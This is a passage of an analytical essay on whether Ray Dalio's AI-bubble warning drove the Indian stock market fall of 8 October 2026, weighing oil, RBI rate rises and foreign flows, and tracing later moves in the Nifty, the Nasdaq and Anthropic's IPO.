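The Hitavada's *Stock investors’ wealth drops by Rs 10 lakh cr as markets bleed* (2026) gives the most exact closing figure, a loss of Rs 10.02 lakh crore in investors' wealth, which left companies on the Bombay exchange worth Rs 461 lakh crore, or $4.76 trillion. Yadav's *Sensex Crashes 863 Points, Nifty Slips Below 22,300* (2026) puts the loss at Rs 7.69 lakh crore by noon, and Amar Ujala's Hindi report *द बोनस मार्केट अपडेट* (2026) puts it at Rs 11.37 lakh crore after the close.

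The whole market lost 2.1% of its value, based on The Hitavada's figures. This was more than either index lost, because smaller companies' shares fell further. Those shares also recovered less. On Friday the Sensex regained 84% of the points it had lost, but investors got back only about Rs 3 lakh crore, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *Stock Market Rally* (2026).

Yadav and Bhardwaj both called the day a "bloodbath". The headline of Moneycontrol Hindi's closing report (2026) has the Sensex "blood red". These words are too strong for a 1.64% fall. By a rough count, the Nifty fell by at least that much on about 20 days from 2022 to 2025, or five days a year, although most of them came in 2022. It had fallen almost as far on 28 September, when it lost 1.56%, according to Nair (2026), in *Investors Lose Nearly Rs 9 Lakh Crore As Sensex Tanks 1,180 Points*. (The 1,180 points in that headline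 were also an intraday figure, as the Sensex closed down 1,124.)

For comparison, the Nifty fell 13% on 23 March 2020, as India went into lockdown, and 5.9% on 4 June 2024, when the general election result surprised investors. Indian exchanges halt trading only when an index moves by 10%. "Crash" would better describe the whole year, because the Sensex had lost 16% since the start of 2026, about a thirteenth of it on 8 October.

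### How Indian outlets used the warning

Business Today's *Ray Dalio warns AI bubble could burst* (2026) is the clearest case of an Indian outlet linking Dalio to the falls. It came out at 2:55 p.m. on 8 October, while shares were still dropping. The full headline adds "what Indian stock investors should know", and the summary begins "Market selloff". A reader could easily conclude that Dalio had frightened investors.

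But neither the headline nor the summary claims this. According to the summary, Systematix, an Indian broker, thought investors were reassessing earnings and valuations because of inflation. Systematix added that this was "not a passing dip in sentiment". If that is right, Dalio's warning is a less likely cause, because a famous investor's gloomy speech would affect sentiment first. The file name of the article's picture also mentions money moving to emerging markets if the AI trade cools, which would help Indian shares.

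Business Today did not repeat the connection in its main market report that afternoon, *Market extends fall as Nifty hits 52 week low* (2026). The report, published two and a half hours later, put the two-day loss at nearly Rs 13 lakh crore. Its topic tags include oil, US bond yields, the RBI's rate and foreign selling, but not Dalio or AI.

Business Today (2025) had already linked Dalio to India when he warned of a bubble in November 2025, suggesting that India "might be the twist". Dalio's name attracts readers, but an Indian magazine also has to give its readers a reason to care about a speech on American technology shares, and the fall on 8 October provided one.

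Other outlets reported Dalio's warning and the fall in Indian shares separately. The wire service IANS did not mention Indian shares in its 7 October story on Dalio's remarks, or Dalio in its later summary of the week's trading. Yadav lists five causes for the fall on 8 October: oil, foreign selling, the RBI, weak markets abroad and a slump in the shares of the Adani Group, an Indian conglomerate. The Hitavada lists much the same causes, except for Adani.

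The Hindi press gave similar explanations. Moneycontrol Hindi's *Stock Market Crash* (2026) listed four reasons for the fall and included oil and foreign selling in its summary, and Amar Ujala blamed oil and the RBI. Jagran's *Stock Market Crash* (2026) focused on the RBI, bond yields and foreign selling, and mentioned AI only in its illustration credit.

Indian reporters blamed AI for market falls on other days. In February, News Arena's *Indian markets bleed ₹1.94 lakh cr in two days* (2026) attributed a fall to fears that AI would disrupt existing businesses. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Sensex sinks 463 points in early trade and Nifty falls below 25,400*, linked a fall on 20 November to worldwide selling of AI shares. If reporters had seen signs of an AI scare on 8 October, they would probably have said so.

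American headlines sometimes go further than Business Today did. In November 2025 Fortune reported in the headline of Roytburg's article that Nvidia had turned negative "after" Dalio's warning. The S&P 500 had been up nearly 2% that morning and was slightly down by midday. The order of events is right, but many readers will take "after" to mean "because of".

### Weighing the causes that reporters named

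Most of the listed causes had been present for weeks. Investors were just as worried about US yields on 5 October, yet Indian shares rose that day and the next. Shares rose again on 9 October, although yields were still high and foreigners were still selling. Such conditions can help explain why the market was low that autumn, but they are much less useful for explaining why it fell on Thursday and rose on Friday.

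Oil explains the fall better, because its price changed direction when the market did. Brent jumped on Thursday as shares fell, and eased on Friday as they recovered. India imports nearly nine-tenths of its oil, about 5 million barrels a day, so a rise of about $4.25 a barrel costs it nearly $8 billion over a year. That is far less than the $103 billion that shares lost, based on The Hitavada's figures. Oil must therefore have hurt shares mostly indirectly, since more expensive fuel raises inflation, weakens the rupee and makes further rate rises more likely.

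Oil explains only part of the fall. Brent was above $107 in late September, higher than on 8 October, but the Sensex closed lower on 8 October than on 28 September. The RBI's decision came between those dates. Vinod Nair of the broker Geojit blamed "the ripple effects of hawkish RBI policy" for Thursday's selling. A rate rise lowers the present value of future profits in India, as it does in the United States, and makes loans more expensive for property buyers. Property shares were among the worst performers.

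The rate rise is a good explanation for Wednesday's fall but only a partial one for Thursday's, unless the jump in oil made investors take the promise of more tightening more seriously. The RBI announced its decision on Wednesday, so investors had already had most of a trading day and a night to think about it when the Sensex opened flat on Thursday.

Foreign institutional investors, the overseas funds that trade Indian shares, sold Rs 6,121 crore (about $630 million) more than they bought on Wednesday, according to the exchanges' daily figures. Reporters used this figure to explain Thursday's fall, although it was for the day before. The net sales equalled only 0.013% of the market's value. Even if each rupee withdrawn lowered that value by five rupees, as Gabaix and Koijen estimated for American shares, sales of that size would lower it by less than 0.1%.

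High US yields partly caused the foreign selling. If a foreign fund expects Indian shares to return 10% a year in rupees and the rupee to lose 4% against the dollar, it expects to earn 1.10 × 0.96 − 1, or 5.6%, in dollars. A US government bond that pays 5.3% offers nearly as much with far less risk.

Adani Green Energy fell nearly 9%, Adani Enterprises around 8% and Adani Ports over 4%. But when a company that makes up 1% of the Sensex falls by 4%, the index drops by only 0.04%, or 29 of the 1,045 points. Yadav's list gives its five causes headings of about the same size, so the headings don't show how much each cause mattered.

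### Could the warning have moved Indian shares?

Dalio's remarks reached Indian investors on Wednesday. Tan's article for the Business Times went online at 10:46 a.m. Indian time, and IANS sent out its story at 12:20 p.m. The Indian market was open until 3:30 p.m., so traders had at least three hours to react. The RBI had also raised rates that day, and the Sensex lost 0.6%.

The Sensex opened 29 points up on Thursday and fell over the following hours. If investors had needed the night to take in Dalio's message, they would have sold at the opening. Business Today's article on Dalio could not have caused most of the fall either, because the index was already down more than 1,100 points when the article was published.

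The losses across industries don't look like an AI scare. Metal shares were down 3.23% at 2:30 p.m., oil and gas 2.60%, property 2.39% and drug companies 2.13%, according to Jagran. Few of these companies have much to do with AI. Ajit Mishra of the broker Religare said IT was the only sector to show some resilience. The IT companies Tech Mahindra and Infosys were among the few Sensex members that rose.

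This evidence is weaker than it appears because Indian IT companies, unlike Nvidia, mostly sell programmers' work to foreign clients. The fear in February was that AI would replace that work. Investors who believed Dalio might even have bought IT shares, expecting a weaker AI industry to compete less with these companies. The falling rupee also helps them, since they earn dollars and pay most of their staff in rupees. So the strength of IT shares doesn't rule out that the warning affected the market, though the weakness of metal, property and drug shares is harder to reconcile with such an effect.

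American AI shares are a better test of the warning's effect, because Dalio's warning was mainly about them. The Nasdaq 100 seems to have fallen only about 0.4% on the day he spoke, so the warning is unlikely to have caused a 1.44% fall in an index of Indian banks, carmakers and power companies.

Wall Street sold off on Thursday because of new doubts about AI spending, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *Asian Market Today* (2026). But New York opens at 7 p.m. Indian time, three and a half hours after the Indian market closes, so the sell-off came too late to affect Thursday's fall in Indian shares. If AI worries were driving Indian shares, they should have fallen on Friday morning, as Japanese shares did, but Indian shares rose by more than 1%. TCS's results and cheaper oil may have hidden a small effect from AI worries, but not a large one.

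The Nifty had also stayed broadly flat that summer during a bigger fall in the Nasdaq Composite, which lost 10.1% between 1 June and 29 July, according to a blog post by the Indian broker Sahi.

### What research says about news and share prices

Financial reporters have to explain the market every day, even when there is no good explanation. In *What Moves Stock Prices?* (1989), David Cutler, James Poterba and Lawrence Summers tested how well news explains movements in share prices. They first compared American share returns from 1926 to 1985 with unexpected changes in dividends, industrial production, the money supply, inflation and interest rates. They found it difficult to explain more than a third of the variation in returns this way.

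The three economists then looked at 49 major political and military events between 1941 and 1987. The S&P index rose or fell by an average of 1.46% on those days, compared with 0.56% on all days. Shares fell by 4.4% after the attack on Pearl Harbor and by 2.8% when President Kennedy was shot. Important news clearly moves prices, but often by less than one might expect.

Finally, they took the 50 largest daily moves since the Second World War and checked how the New York Times had explained each one. For many, they found no news that seemed important enough to explain the move. After a fall of 6.7% on 3 September 1946, the newspaper reported that there was no basic reason for it.

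The fall of 8 October was much smaller than most of the moves on that list, and the jump in oil was real news. Still, the study is a reason to doubt any simple explanation of the day, including one based on oil and the RBI. Some of the 1,045-point fall may have had no outside cause, with investors selling because prices were already falling or because the Nifty had dropped below a level that traders were watching.

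*Giving Content to Investor Sentiment* (2007), by Paul Tetlock of Columbia Business School, tests whether gloomy journalism itself lowers stock prices. Tetlock used a computer to count the words in a daily Wall Street Journal market column from 1984 to 1999 by category, using 77 categories from a psychological dictionary. He reduced these to a single measure of pessimism and checked whether pessimism on one day predicted the Dow Jones index on the next, after allowing for recent returns and trading volume.

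When the column's pessimism rose by one standard deviation (a typical day's variation), the Dow's return the next day was only about 0.08 percentage points lower. Most of that loss disappeared within a week, which suggests that the column affected investors' mood and contained little new information about companies.

A fall of 0.08% would be about 59 points on the Sensex. The fall on 8 October was 18 times as large. An effect measured on American shares in the 1980s and 1990s may not carry over exactly to India in 2026. A warning from Dalio may also be more alarming than an ordinary newspaper column, but it would have to be far more alarming to explain a fall of that size.

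Prices may have rebounded on Friday because a scare had pushed them too low on Thursday and then passed, which would match the reversal that Tetlock found. But cheaper oil and good results from TCS would also have raised prices, and one rebound isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Tetlock also found the reverse, that falls in the market led to more pessimistic columns. Business Today's article fits this pattern well, because the market's fall gave an editor a good reason to publish a day-old warning.

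### Rising rates as a shared cause

Dalio and the sellers of Indian shares were responding to some of the same conditions. High bond yields, one of the triggers he had named, also gave foreign funds a reason to leave India, and the inflation worries behind those yields had pushed the RBI to raise its own rate. An investor who sold Indian shares because a US government bond paid 5.3% would have sold them even without Dalio's warning.

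Two events with a shared cause tend to coincide even if neither affects the other, so it helps to look at days when only one of the possible causes was present. The Nifty fell 1.56% on 28 September, when oil and yields were high and Dalio's previous warning was almost a week old. It rose 1.3% on 9 October, when oil was cheaper, although his latest warning was still in the news and Wall Street had just sold AI shares. Two days are a small sample, but both point to oil and rates rather than the warning.

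The timing may also be partly chance. Suppose famous investors issue one widely reported warning a month, and the Nifty falls by 1.64% or more on 2% of trading days. The chance of such a fall on the day of a warning or the day after is then about 4%. Over a year of 12 warnings, the chance of this happening at least once is 1 − 0.96¹², or about 39%. The chance would have been higher in a year as bad for Indian shares as 2026.

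## Would an end to the AI boom hurt or help Indian shares?

A moderate fall in AI shares would probably help Indian shares a little, because India has few AI companies and foreign funds want somewhere else to invest. A crash that damaged the American economy would very likely hurt Indian shares. Indian commentators argued about both cases in the weeks after Dalio's warning, while the Nifty rose about 15%.

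### The case that India would gain

On 26 October, with the Nasdaq Composite down 6% in under three weeks, Business Today's *AI trade unravels* (2026) asked whether the Indian market was "set to gain". Months earlier, the investment bank Jefferies had called India the "inverse AI trade" (Business Today, *Why India's stock market is the 'inverse AI trade', according to Jefferies*, 2026). Jefferies thought foreigners were leaving India to buy into AI-heavy markets such as South Korea and Taiwan, not because Indian companies were doing badly. If Jefferies was right, the end of the AI boom should bring their money back.

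VK Vijayakumar, chief investment strategist at Geojit, made the same argument in June, calling the AI trade the main reason for foreign selling, according to IANS's *Early signs of AI trade cooling down likely to trigger forex inflows* (2026). By mid-November the Indian government's chief economic adviser, V Anantha Nageswaran, was crediting India's "status as a non-AI play" with drawing foreign institutions back. Bloomberg's *India to Benefit From Unwinding of AI Trade* (2026) reports that he also expected cheaper oil to help.

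Indonesia is the other large Asian market with little exposure to AI, but in October the index company MSCI proposed removing it from the emerging-market group, which many funds follow. Mali Chivakul of Bank J. Safra Sarasin thought this left India as the main beneficiary, according to IANS's *India emerges as main beneficiary of market rotation away from AI-themed stock* (2026). In the same article, Cameron Systermans of the consultancy Marsh confirmed that foreign money had returned but said it was unclear how long the shift would last.

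### The case that India would suffer

The economic commentator Vivek Kaul was less hopeful. In *AI, Oil and Why Dalal Street Has Little Reason to Relax* (Dalal Street is home to the Bombay exchange in Mumbai), Kaul (2026) accepted that an AI crash could drive money out of American shares. But according to the article's summary, investors who bet on that money going to India "may be in for an expensive surprise".

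P. Krishnan of Spark Investment Management thought the worst of the foreign selling was over. But he worried, according to Moneycontrol's *Daily Voice* (2026), that a burst bubble might damage the American economy, which would make investors avoid risk everywhere and could hurt all emerging markets. In Business Today's *Ray Dalio says markets are in a bubble* (2025), Vijayakumar said that India could gain from a shift in flows, but also that "a big crash would impact all markets".

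An example shows how both sides can be right. Suppose a fund has $10 billion, with $6 billion in AI shares and $500 million, or 5%, in India. If AI shares fall by 40%, the fund shrinks to $7.6 billion, and India's share rises to 6.6% without the manager buying anything there. To get back to 5%, the manager has to sell $120 million of Indian shares. If clients also withdraw a tenth of their money, the fund sells another $38 million. A manager who instead wants 8% of the fund in India would buy $108 million of Indian shares, before any withdrawals.

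A fall in AI shares destroys wealth, in Dalio's terms, but does not release money to invest elsewhere. Money therefore moves to India only if fund managers come to prefer Indian shares.

Analysts at Kotak Institutional Equities expected the AI sell-off to affect sentiment in India but have little effect on company profits. They named oil as the main influence on Indian shares in the short term and earnings in the medium term, according to Free Press Journal's *Will Indian Markets Weather The Global AI Storm?* (2026).

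### How much AI is in the index?

At the end of 2025 the chipmaker TSMC made up roughly 40% of Taiwan's main index, and Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix together made up about a third of South Korea's Kospi. The Nifty has no comparable company. Its IT members, mostly software exporters, made up about a tenth of the index, while banks and other financial companies made up more than a third.

If companies that make up a third of an index lose half their value, the index drops by about 17%, but if they make up only a tenth, it drops by 5%. Kaul blamed Samsung and SK Hynix for most of the Kospi's 44% fall between 22 June and his article of 9 November.

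It is also unclear whether Indian software companies would lose from an AI bust. Bad news for AI can help them if it eases the fear that AI will replace their programmers. In July the Nifty IT index gained 16.77% as chip shares fell, and a manager at Equirus Wealth linked the two moves, according to Business Today's *Nifty IT stocks rebound in July as semiconductor shares falter* (2026).

But these exporters earn much of their revenue from American companies, which would probably cut their technology budgets in a recession. The July rally doesn't test this, because chip shares fell then without an American recession.

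### Foreign funds and Indian savers

Foreign institutional investors sold more Indian shares than they bought in each of the 16 months from July 2025 to October 2026. IANS's *FIIs pump record Rs 1.01 lakh crore into Indian equities in November* (2026) puts their net sales at Rs 6.32 lakh crore, an average of about Rs 39,500 crore a month. The Nifty fell by no more than 13% in that time.

Indian households' monthly investments would soften the blow if foreigners pulled out during an American crash, as long as households kept making them. Households pay more than Rs 32,000 crore a month into mutual funds through plans that collect a fixed sum each month, according to Free Press Journal's *Foreign Investors Pour In ₹1.29 Lakh Crore* (2026). That equals about 80% of the average foreign selling, though some of the money goes into bonds and some savers later withdraw theirs.

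Foreign investors returned to Indian shares in November. *FIIs Make Record Comeback With ₹1.43 Lakh Crore Inflows* (Yadav, 2026) puts their net purchases by the 26th at Rs 1.43 lakh crore, or about $15 billion, which was twice the previous monthly record. Other counts for the month range from Rs 1.30 lakh crore to the Rs 1.54 lakh crore in Moneycontrol's *नवंबर में FPI की रिकॉर्ड वापसी* (2026).

Vijayakumar told Yadav that nearly half of the money withdrawn over the previous ten months had returned, which seems high. Foreigners had withdrawn Rs 2.84 lakh crore in 2026 by early June, and they took out another $7.34 billion, or about Rs 70,000 crore, in September, according to The New Indian Express' *Foreign investors pump $8.9 bn into D-Street in November* (2026). Those two amounts alone suggest that about 40% came back. The returned money was less than a quarter of what foreigners withdrew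 over all 16 months of selling.

The purchases were also too small to explain the rise in share prices by themselves. They equalled about 0.3% of the market's value in early October. If each rupee spent raised that value by five rupees, as Gabaix and Koijen estimated for American shares, the effect would be about 1.6%. The Sensex gained nearly 11% in November, according to the Free Press Journal. Indian institutions also sold a net Rs 55,454 crore that month, so the combined effect should have been smaller still. Either buying and selling moves prices several times more in India than in America, or most of the rise came from investors deciding that Indian companies were worth more.

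### Were Indian shares cheap?

In mid-November the MSCI India index traded at about 20 times the next year's expected earnings, below its five-year average, according to Hedgeweek's *Indian equities rebound as global investors rotate away from AI stocks*. The index had risen 11% from its October low, so at the low it traded at about 18 times expected earnings if forecasts had not changed.

At 20 times earnings, a company earns 5% a year on its share price. Ten-year US government bonds also paid about 5% at the time, with no risk from the rupee. Indian shares were therefore cheap only by Indian standards, and foreign buyers were relying on growth. Growth looked good that quarter, with Bank of America estimating that Nifty companies' earnings had risen 18% from a year earlier, compared with 13% in the previous quarter.

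Bank of America also calculated that active fund managers held $74 billion less in Indian shares than their benchmark indexes would imply, about five times what foreigners bought in November. Optimists treat this shortfall as future buying, but managers can stay below their benchmark for years, and had been doing so. Some had started to increase their holdings, including Calamos Investments, which raised India's share of its emerging-market portfolio to more than 10%, from 1% or 2% a year earlier. Goldman Sachs recommended holding more Indian shares than the benchmark.

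India's weight in the MSCI emerging-market index rose to 14.7%. A Hindi article in Moneycontrol (2026) attributes the increase to buying by returning foreign funds. But index weights depend on market values, so the fall in Korean and Taiwanese shares would have raised India's weight even without that buying.

### Do Indian shares follow the Nasdaq?

Correlation measures how closely two markets move together, from −1 (always in opposite directions) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (in perfect step). It usually rises in a crisis, partly for a mechanical reason. Suppose the Nifty moves by b% for every 1% move in the Nasdaq, and also moves for Indian reasons of its own. Then:

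correlation = b × s / √(b² × s² + e²)

Here s is the size of a typical daily move in the Nasdaq, and e is the size of a typical daily move in the Nifty for Indian reasons. If b is 0.3 and e is 1%, the correlation is 0.29 when the Nasdaq typically moves by 1% a day. It rises to 0.67 when the Nasdaq typically moves by 3%, although India is no more sensitive to the Nasdaq than before. Indian shares would therefore do least to offset an investor's losses on AI shares when those losses are biggest.

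Worse for such investors, François Longin and Bruno Solnik found in a 2001 study of five rich countries' markets from 1959 to 1996 that correlations between markets rose when prices fell sharply, but not when prices rose sharply. Large moves alone therefore could not explain the pattern. India was not in their sample, but it probably isn't an exception, because foreign funds play a big part in its market.

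In 2026, Indian shares seemed to follow AI shares over hours and days but not over weeks. The Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% on 5 November, but the Nifty ended that week higher. On the morning of 20 November, the Nifty dropped 0.66% to 25,345 as AI shares slid worldwide, Bhardwaj reported. It seems to have closed near 25,800, above the previous day's close, judging by the weekly figures in IANS's *FII inflows in Indian markets reach Rs 1,29,579 crore in November* (2026). Around 23 November, the Sensex fell as much as 1,484 points, or 1.8%, according to a headline linked in Free Press Journal's *India Draws Foreign Flows, AI Sell-Off Spurs Market Rotation* (2026), but it finished the week only 0.69% lower.

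### What happened after the dot-com boom

Indian shares fell sharply in the last big technology bust. The Nifty peaked at 1,756 on 11 February 2000, a month before the Nasdaq, and fell 51% to 854 by 21 September 2001. The Nasdaq Composite lost 78% between March 2000 and October 2002.

Foreign institutions bought more Indian shares than they sold in each of those three years. So the money that optimists hope for in 2026 did arrive in 2000, but share prices still halved. India's software exports also kept growing, but their growth rate fell from over 50% a year to below 30%, and investors who had paid for the faster growth lost heavily.

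This is an imperfect test, because India had its own technology bubble in 2000. A share-price manipulation scandal around the broker Ketan Parekh also broke in March 2001, and the low came ten days after the 11 September attacks. No shares in the Nifty of 2026 had risen as Indian software shares did in 1999. The later years also partly support the optimists. The Nifty rose more than sixfold between spring 2003 and January 2008 as foreign money poured into emerging markets, but that rally began three years after the Nasdaq peaked.

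The crash of 2008 is closer to what Krishnan fears. It began in American housing, and many investors had expected India's growth to protect the country. Foreign funds sold about Rs 53,000 crore of Indian shares that year, and the Nifty lost 52%. Oil fell from over $140 a barrel to around $40 in the second half of the year, which should have helped India but could not make up for a worldwide recession.

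### The Nifty after 12 October

The recovery in 2026 began slowly. *Stock market crash wipes out nearly Rs 5 lakh crore today* (Rao, 2026) attributes the Nifty's 1.11% fall on 19 October to bank and IT selling and expensive oil. Three days later, twice as many Indian shares were falling as rising, and Business Today's *Market crash* (2026) reported the weakest month by that measure since March. American AI shares were already falling, but India gained no obvious benefit from their fall at first.

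| Date in 2026 | Nifty close | Change since 8 October |
|---|---:|---:|
| 8 October | 22,231.80 | – |
| 12 October | 22,363.35 | +0.6% |
| 16 October | 23,146.15 | +4.1% |
| 19 October | 22,888.95 | +3.0% |
| 19 November | about 25,515 | +14.8% |
| 20 November | about 25,800 | +16.1% |
| 27 November | 25,607.20 | +15.2% |
| 4 December | 25,698.90 | +15.6% |

The closes for 16 October and for 19 and 20 November are calculated from later changes. Foreign investors gained even more than the table shows, because the rupee strengthened from about 97 to 92.99 per dollar by late November. With the rise in the Nifty, their total gain was about 20% in dollars.

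Oil is the most likely main cause. Brent crude fell from a peak of $110 a barrel on 16 October to $92.44 by 23 November, according to IANS. At the rate India imports oil, that drop would save the country $32 billion a year, twice what foreigners spent on Indian shares in November.

The timing of the foreign buying also suggests that falling oil prices drove it. Moneycontrol dates the start of the buying to 16 October, the day oil peaked. Korean shares had been falling since June, so if weak AI shares had been enough to send money to India, some of it should have arrived in the summer. Even in October, when foreigners withdrew nearly $45 billion from South Korea and Taiwan, they were net sellers of Indian shares over the month. When oil rose again in the last week of November, the Nifty ended a run of four weekly gains.

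Oil can't explain all of the Nifty's gains, because the index rose 4.1% between 8 and 16 October while Brent was still rising. Some of that was probably a rebound after shares had mostly fallen for nine weeks. Good quarterly results from 35 of the Nifty's 50 companies helped later. Long-term US bond yields also fell 0.33 percentage points from their October highs, which made Indian shares more attractive to foreign investors.

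AI may have contributed through those yields. If Privorotsky was right that AI companies' borrowing pushes up government bond yields, a slower AI boom would lower them and help India, even if no investor moved money from Nvidia shares into Indian bank shares. But cheaper oil also lowers yields by reducing inflation, and the two happened together.

India still had its own inflation problem. On 4 December the RBI raised its main rate by half a percentage point to 6%, twice the increase markets expected. Bank shares rose because investors hoped a large increase now would mean fewer increases later, according to IANS's *Sensex rebounds 430 points, Nifty tops 25,650* (2026).

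Indian shares rose in the autumn while AI shares fell, which supports the optimists' claim that this can happen but is weak evidence that the fall caused the rise. It is also little evidence for or against Krishnan's worry. When Kaul wrote on 9 November, the Nasdaq was 11% below its peak but still 14% above its level at the start of April. Losses of that size give fund managers a reason to diversify but don't force many of them to sell everything they own.

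## What happened to AI shares after the warning?

US technology shares peaked a few hours before Dalio's warning. The Nasdaq Composite closed at a record on 6 October, had fallen 18% by 20 November, and was still 12% below the record on 4 December. Nvidia lost almost half its value in just over six weeks. But the two worst days followed the US midterm elections and news reports of an inquiry into Nvidia's accounts, and neither came up in coverage of Dalio's speech.

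The last column of the table gives the drawdown, the percentage fall from the latest peak.

| Date in 2026 | Nasdaq Composite close | Drawdown |
|---|---:|---:|
| 6 October | 27,599.79 | – |
| 20 October | 26,424.82 | 4.3% |
| 23 October | about 25,900 | 6% |
| 5 November | about 24,300 | almost 12% |
| 13 November | 25,136.27 | 8.9% |
| 19 November | 23,879.20 | 13.5% |
| 20 November | 22,617.73 | 18.1% |
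| 25 November | 23,585.80 | 14.5% |
| 1 December | 24,800.05 | 10.1% |
| 4 December | 24,186 | 12.4% |

### A slow decline in October

On 6 October the S&P 500 also set a record and Nvidia's market value was approaching $6 trillion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026). Lisa Su, head of the chipmaker AMD, said customers wanted more computing power than the industry could supply. Dalio spoke in Singapore less than ten hours after that day's close. US shares slipped on 7 October but recovered much of their early loss.

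The first sharp fall came a week later, on 14 October, when the Nasdaq lost 1.9% after a report that inflation had accelerated in September. The S&P 500 fell 1.1% and the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell only 0.1%, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 10/14/2026* (2026). One would expect this pattern from a rise in interest rates, which hurts fast-growing companies most.

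By 23 October, the Nasdaq was down 6%. Meta and Nvidia had each lost 12% to 13% and Alphabet had lost 8%, Business Today reported before the New York market opened on 26 October.

Investors mostly moved money from AI shares to other shares rather than leaving the market. Between 6 and 20 October, the Dow rose 1.9% and the Nasdaq fell 4.3%. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed on upbeat earnings* (2026) quotes Patrick Ryan of Madison Investments describing clients "rotating out of those [AI] stocks".

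### Election week

The Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. The Nasdaq rose 1.4% the next day, fell 5.5% on 5 November and rose 1.1% on 6 November.

Kaul reports the explanations that investors heard each day. On 4 November, the explanation was that a Democratic Congress would restrain President Trump's military action in the Middle East, which would lower oil prices, inflation and interest rates. On 5 November, it was that investors had remembered that Democrats had campaigned against data centres. On 6 November, it was that investors had decided companies could build them in friendlier states.

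Shares in data-centre companies had already fallen on 4 November, while big technology companies and the rest of the market rose, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). The selling on 5 November was therefore the second day of a fall in AI shares, and it was much worse than the first.

The Nasdaq had its largest daily fall since April 2025. The Philadelphia Semiconductor index, which tracks large chipmakers listed in the United States, lost 12%. AMD fell 17%, Nvidia 9% and the neocloud Nebius 15%, but Amazon and Alphabet lost only 2.2% each. The $2.5 trillion in the headline is the market value that the Nasdaq 100 lost.

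Michael O'Rourke of the brokerage JonesTrading thought the governorships mattered most, because state officials can hold up construction. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses could put at risk about 30% of the capacity that companies planned to add in 2028.

A delay alone would not justify such a large fall in chip shares. If chipmakers sold 30% of one year's chips a year late, and investors required a return of 8%, the present value of that year's sales would drop by only about 2%. Investors must have feared that some data centres would never be built, or that growth would slow for years. Some may already have wanted to sell. EconoTimes' *U.S. Stocks Erase Midterm Gains* (2026) points out that news coverage did not establish that the election was the only cause, and that reporters also mentioned doubts about AI valuations.

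### The sell-off around 20 November

The Nasdaq rose over the following week, despite a fall on Friday 13 November. Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops Friday on Nvidia Fallout But Ends the Week Up* links that fall to trouble at Nvidia, which removed its chief executive, Jensen Huang, that month. Nvidia's shares fell that Friday and on every day of the next week.

On Thursday 19 November the selling spread well beyond AI. Shares in more than 90% of S&P 500 companies fell and the index dropped 2%, its sixth loss in a row, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026).

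The falls were larger on Friday, when the Nasdaq dropped 5.28%, the S&P 500 3.70% and the Dow 1.93%. According to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026), Nvidia fell 14% after reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, was examining its accounting. AMD, Broadcom and the memory-chip maker Micron each fell more than 10%. Shares in food and household-goods companies rose.

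Nvidia's own troubles can explain only part of this. The company was worth roughly $3.6 trillion before the fall, so it lost about $0.5 trillion. The Nasdaq 100 lost 5.61%, or about $2 trillion by a rough estimate, so Nvidia accounted for around a quarter of the loss. But its troubles may have caused some of the other losses indirectly, since investors who distrust the accounts of the largest AI supplier have reason to worry about its customers too.

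The Nasdaq fell below its level at the start of the year. AI shares, which had produced most of the market's gains in 2026, also drove the slide, according to the Associated Press' *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (2026).

### The partial recovery

Nvidia unexpectedly reinstated Huang, and its shares led a rally on Monday 23 November. Two days later, with AI shares falling again and new US tariffs on the way, the Nasdaq was down 3.8% before noon. It recovered to close only 0.6% lower, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026). The market rose again on Friday, completing its strongest week in more than a year, according to Troise's *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week* (2026). The week before had been its worst since April 2025.

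The recovery continued into December. On the 1st, Luke Lango, a technology analyst and editor of the newsletter Innovation Investor, said that sellers were "running out of ammunition", according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026).

Three days later he called the latest OpenAI news "arguably the worst news we've seen since the sell-off started". The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. That was almost 20% below the company's target, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026).

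The Nasdaq fell 2.4% on 4 December but ended the week slightly higher. Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as OpenAI Sinks Tech Stocks* reports losses of 12.2% at CoreWeave, 11.5% at Nebius and 9.5% at Oracle, which has a $300 billion data-centre contract with OpenAI. Nvidia fell 7.8% after a report that it had delayed its quarterly accounts. The S&P 500 closed at 7,297, 6.7% below its October record. The Dow closed at 50,760, 1.5% below its level on the day of the S&P 500's record.

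### Anthropic's IPO

After the fall on 5 November, some analysts wondered whether Anthropic would have to postpone its IPO. The company went ahead on 19 November and sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion, roughly as much as SpaceX had raised in June.

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic share price | Compared with the offer price |
|---|---:|---:|
| 19 November, offer price | $83 | – |
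| 19 November, close | about $97 | +17% |
| 20 November | $88.91 | +7% |
| 24 November | $81.90 | −1% |
| 4 December | about $120 | +45% |

*뉴욕증시, 나스닥 5.3% 폭락...기술주 매도세 극심* (이, 2026), a Korean market report, gives the 20 November close, and Reuters' *Nasdaq sinks about 4%* (2026) gives the 24 November close. The December price is calculated from Fortune's figure for the gain.

Investors still wanted new AI shares, since they put $81 billion into Anthropic on a day when most of the market fell. But they were not in a frenzy, as Anthropic's first-day gain of 17% was ordinary. American IPOs since 1980 have gained a little under 20% on average on their first day, according to the finance professor Jay Ritter, and in 1999 the average was around 70%.

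The price over the next two weeks is harder to interpret. The shares were 16% below the first day's close on 24 November and 24% above it on 4 December. The company cannot have changed that much in ten days. A small supply of shares probably made the swings larger. The first day's close valued Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion, which implies around 18 billion shares, so the public had bought only about 5% of them. The price might be much lower if the owners of the other 95% wanted to sell.

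Investors were also choosing between AI companies. Anthropic rose 4.1% on 4 December, when OpenAI's figures hurt many other AI shares. Lango thought demand was shifting rather than collapsing, because Anthropic's revenue was still growing well. If he is right, the IPO is good evidence of demand for Anthropic but weaker evidence of demand for the next AI company to sell shares.

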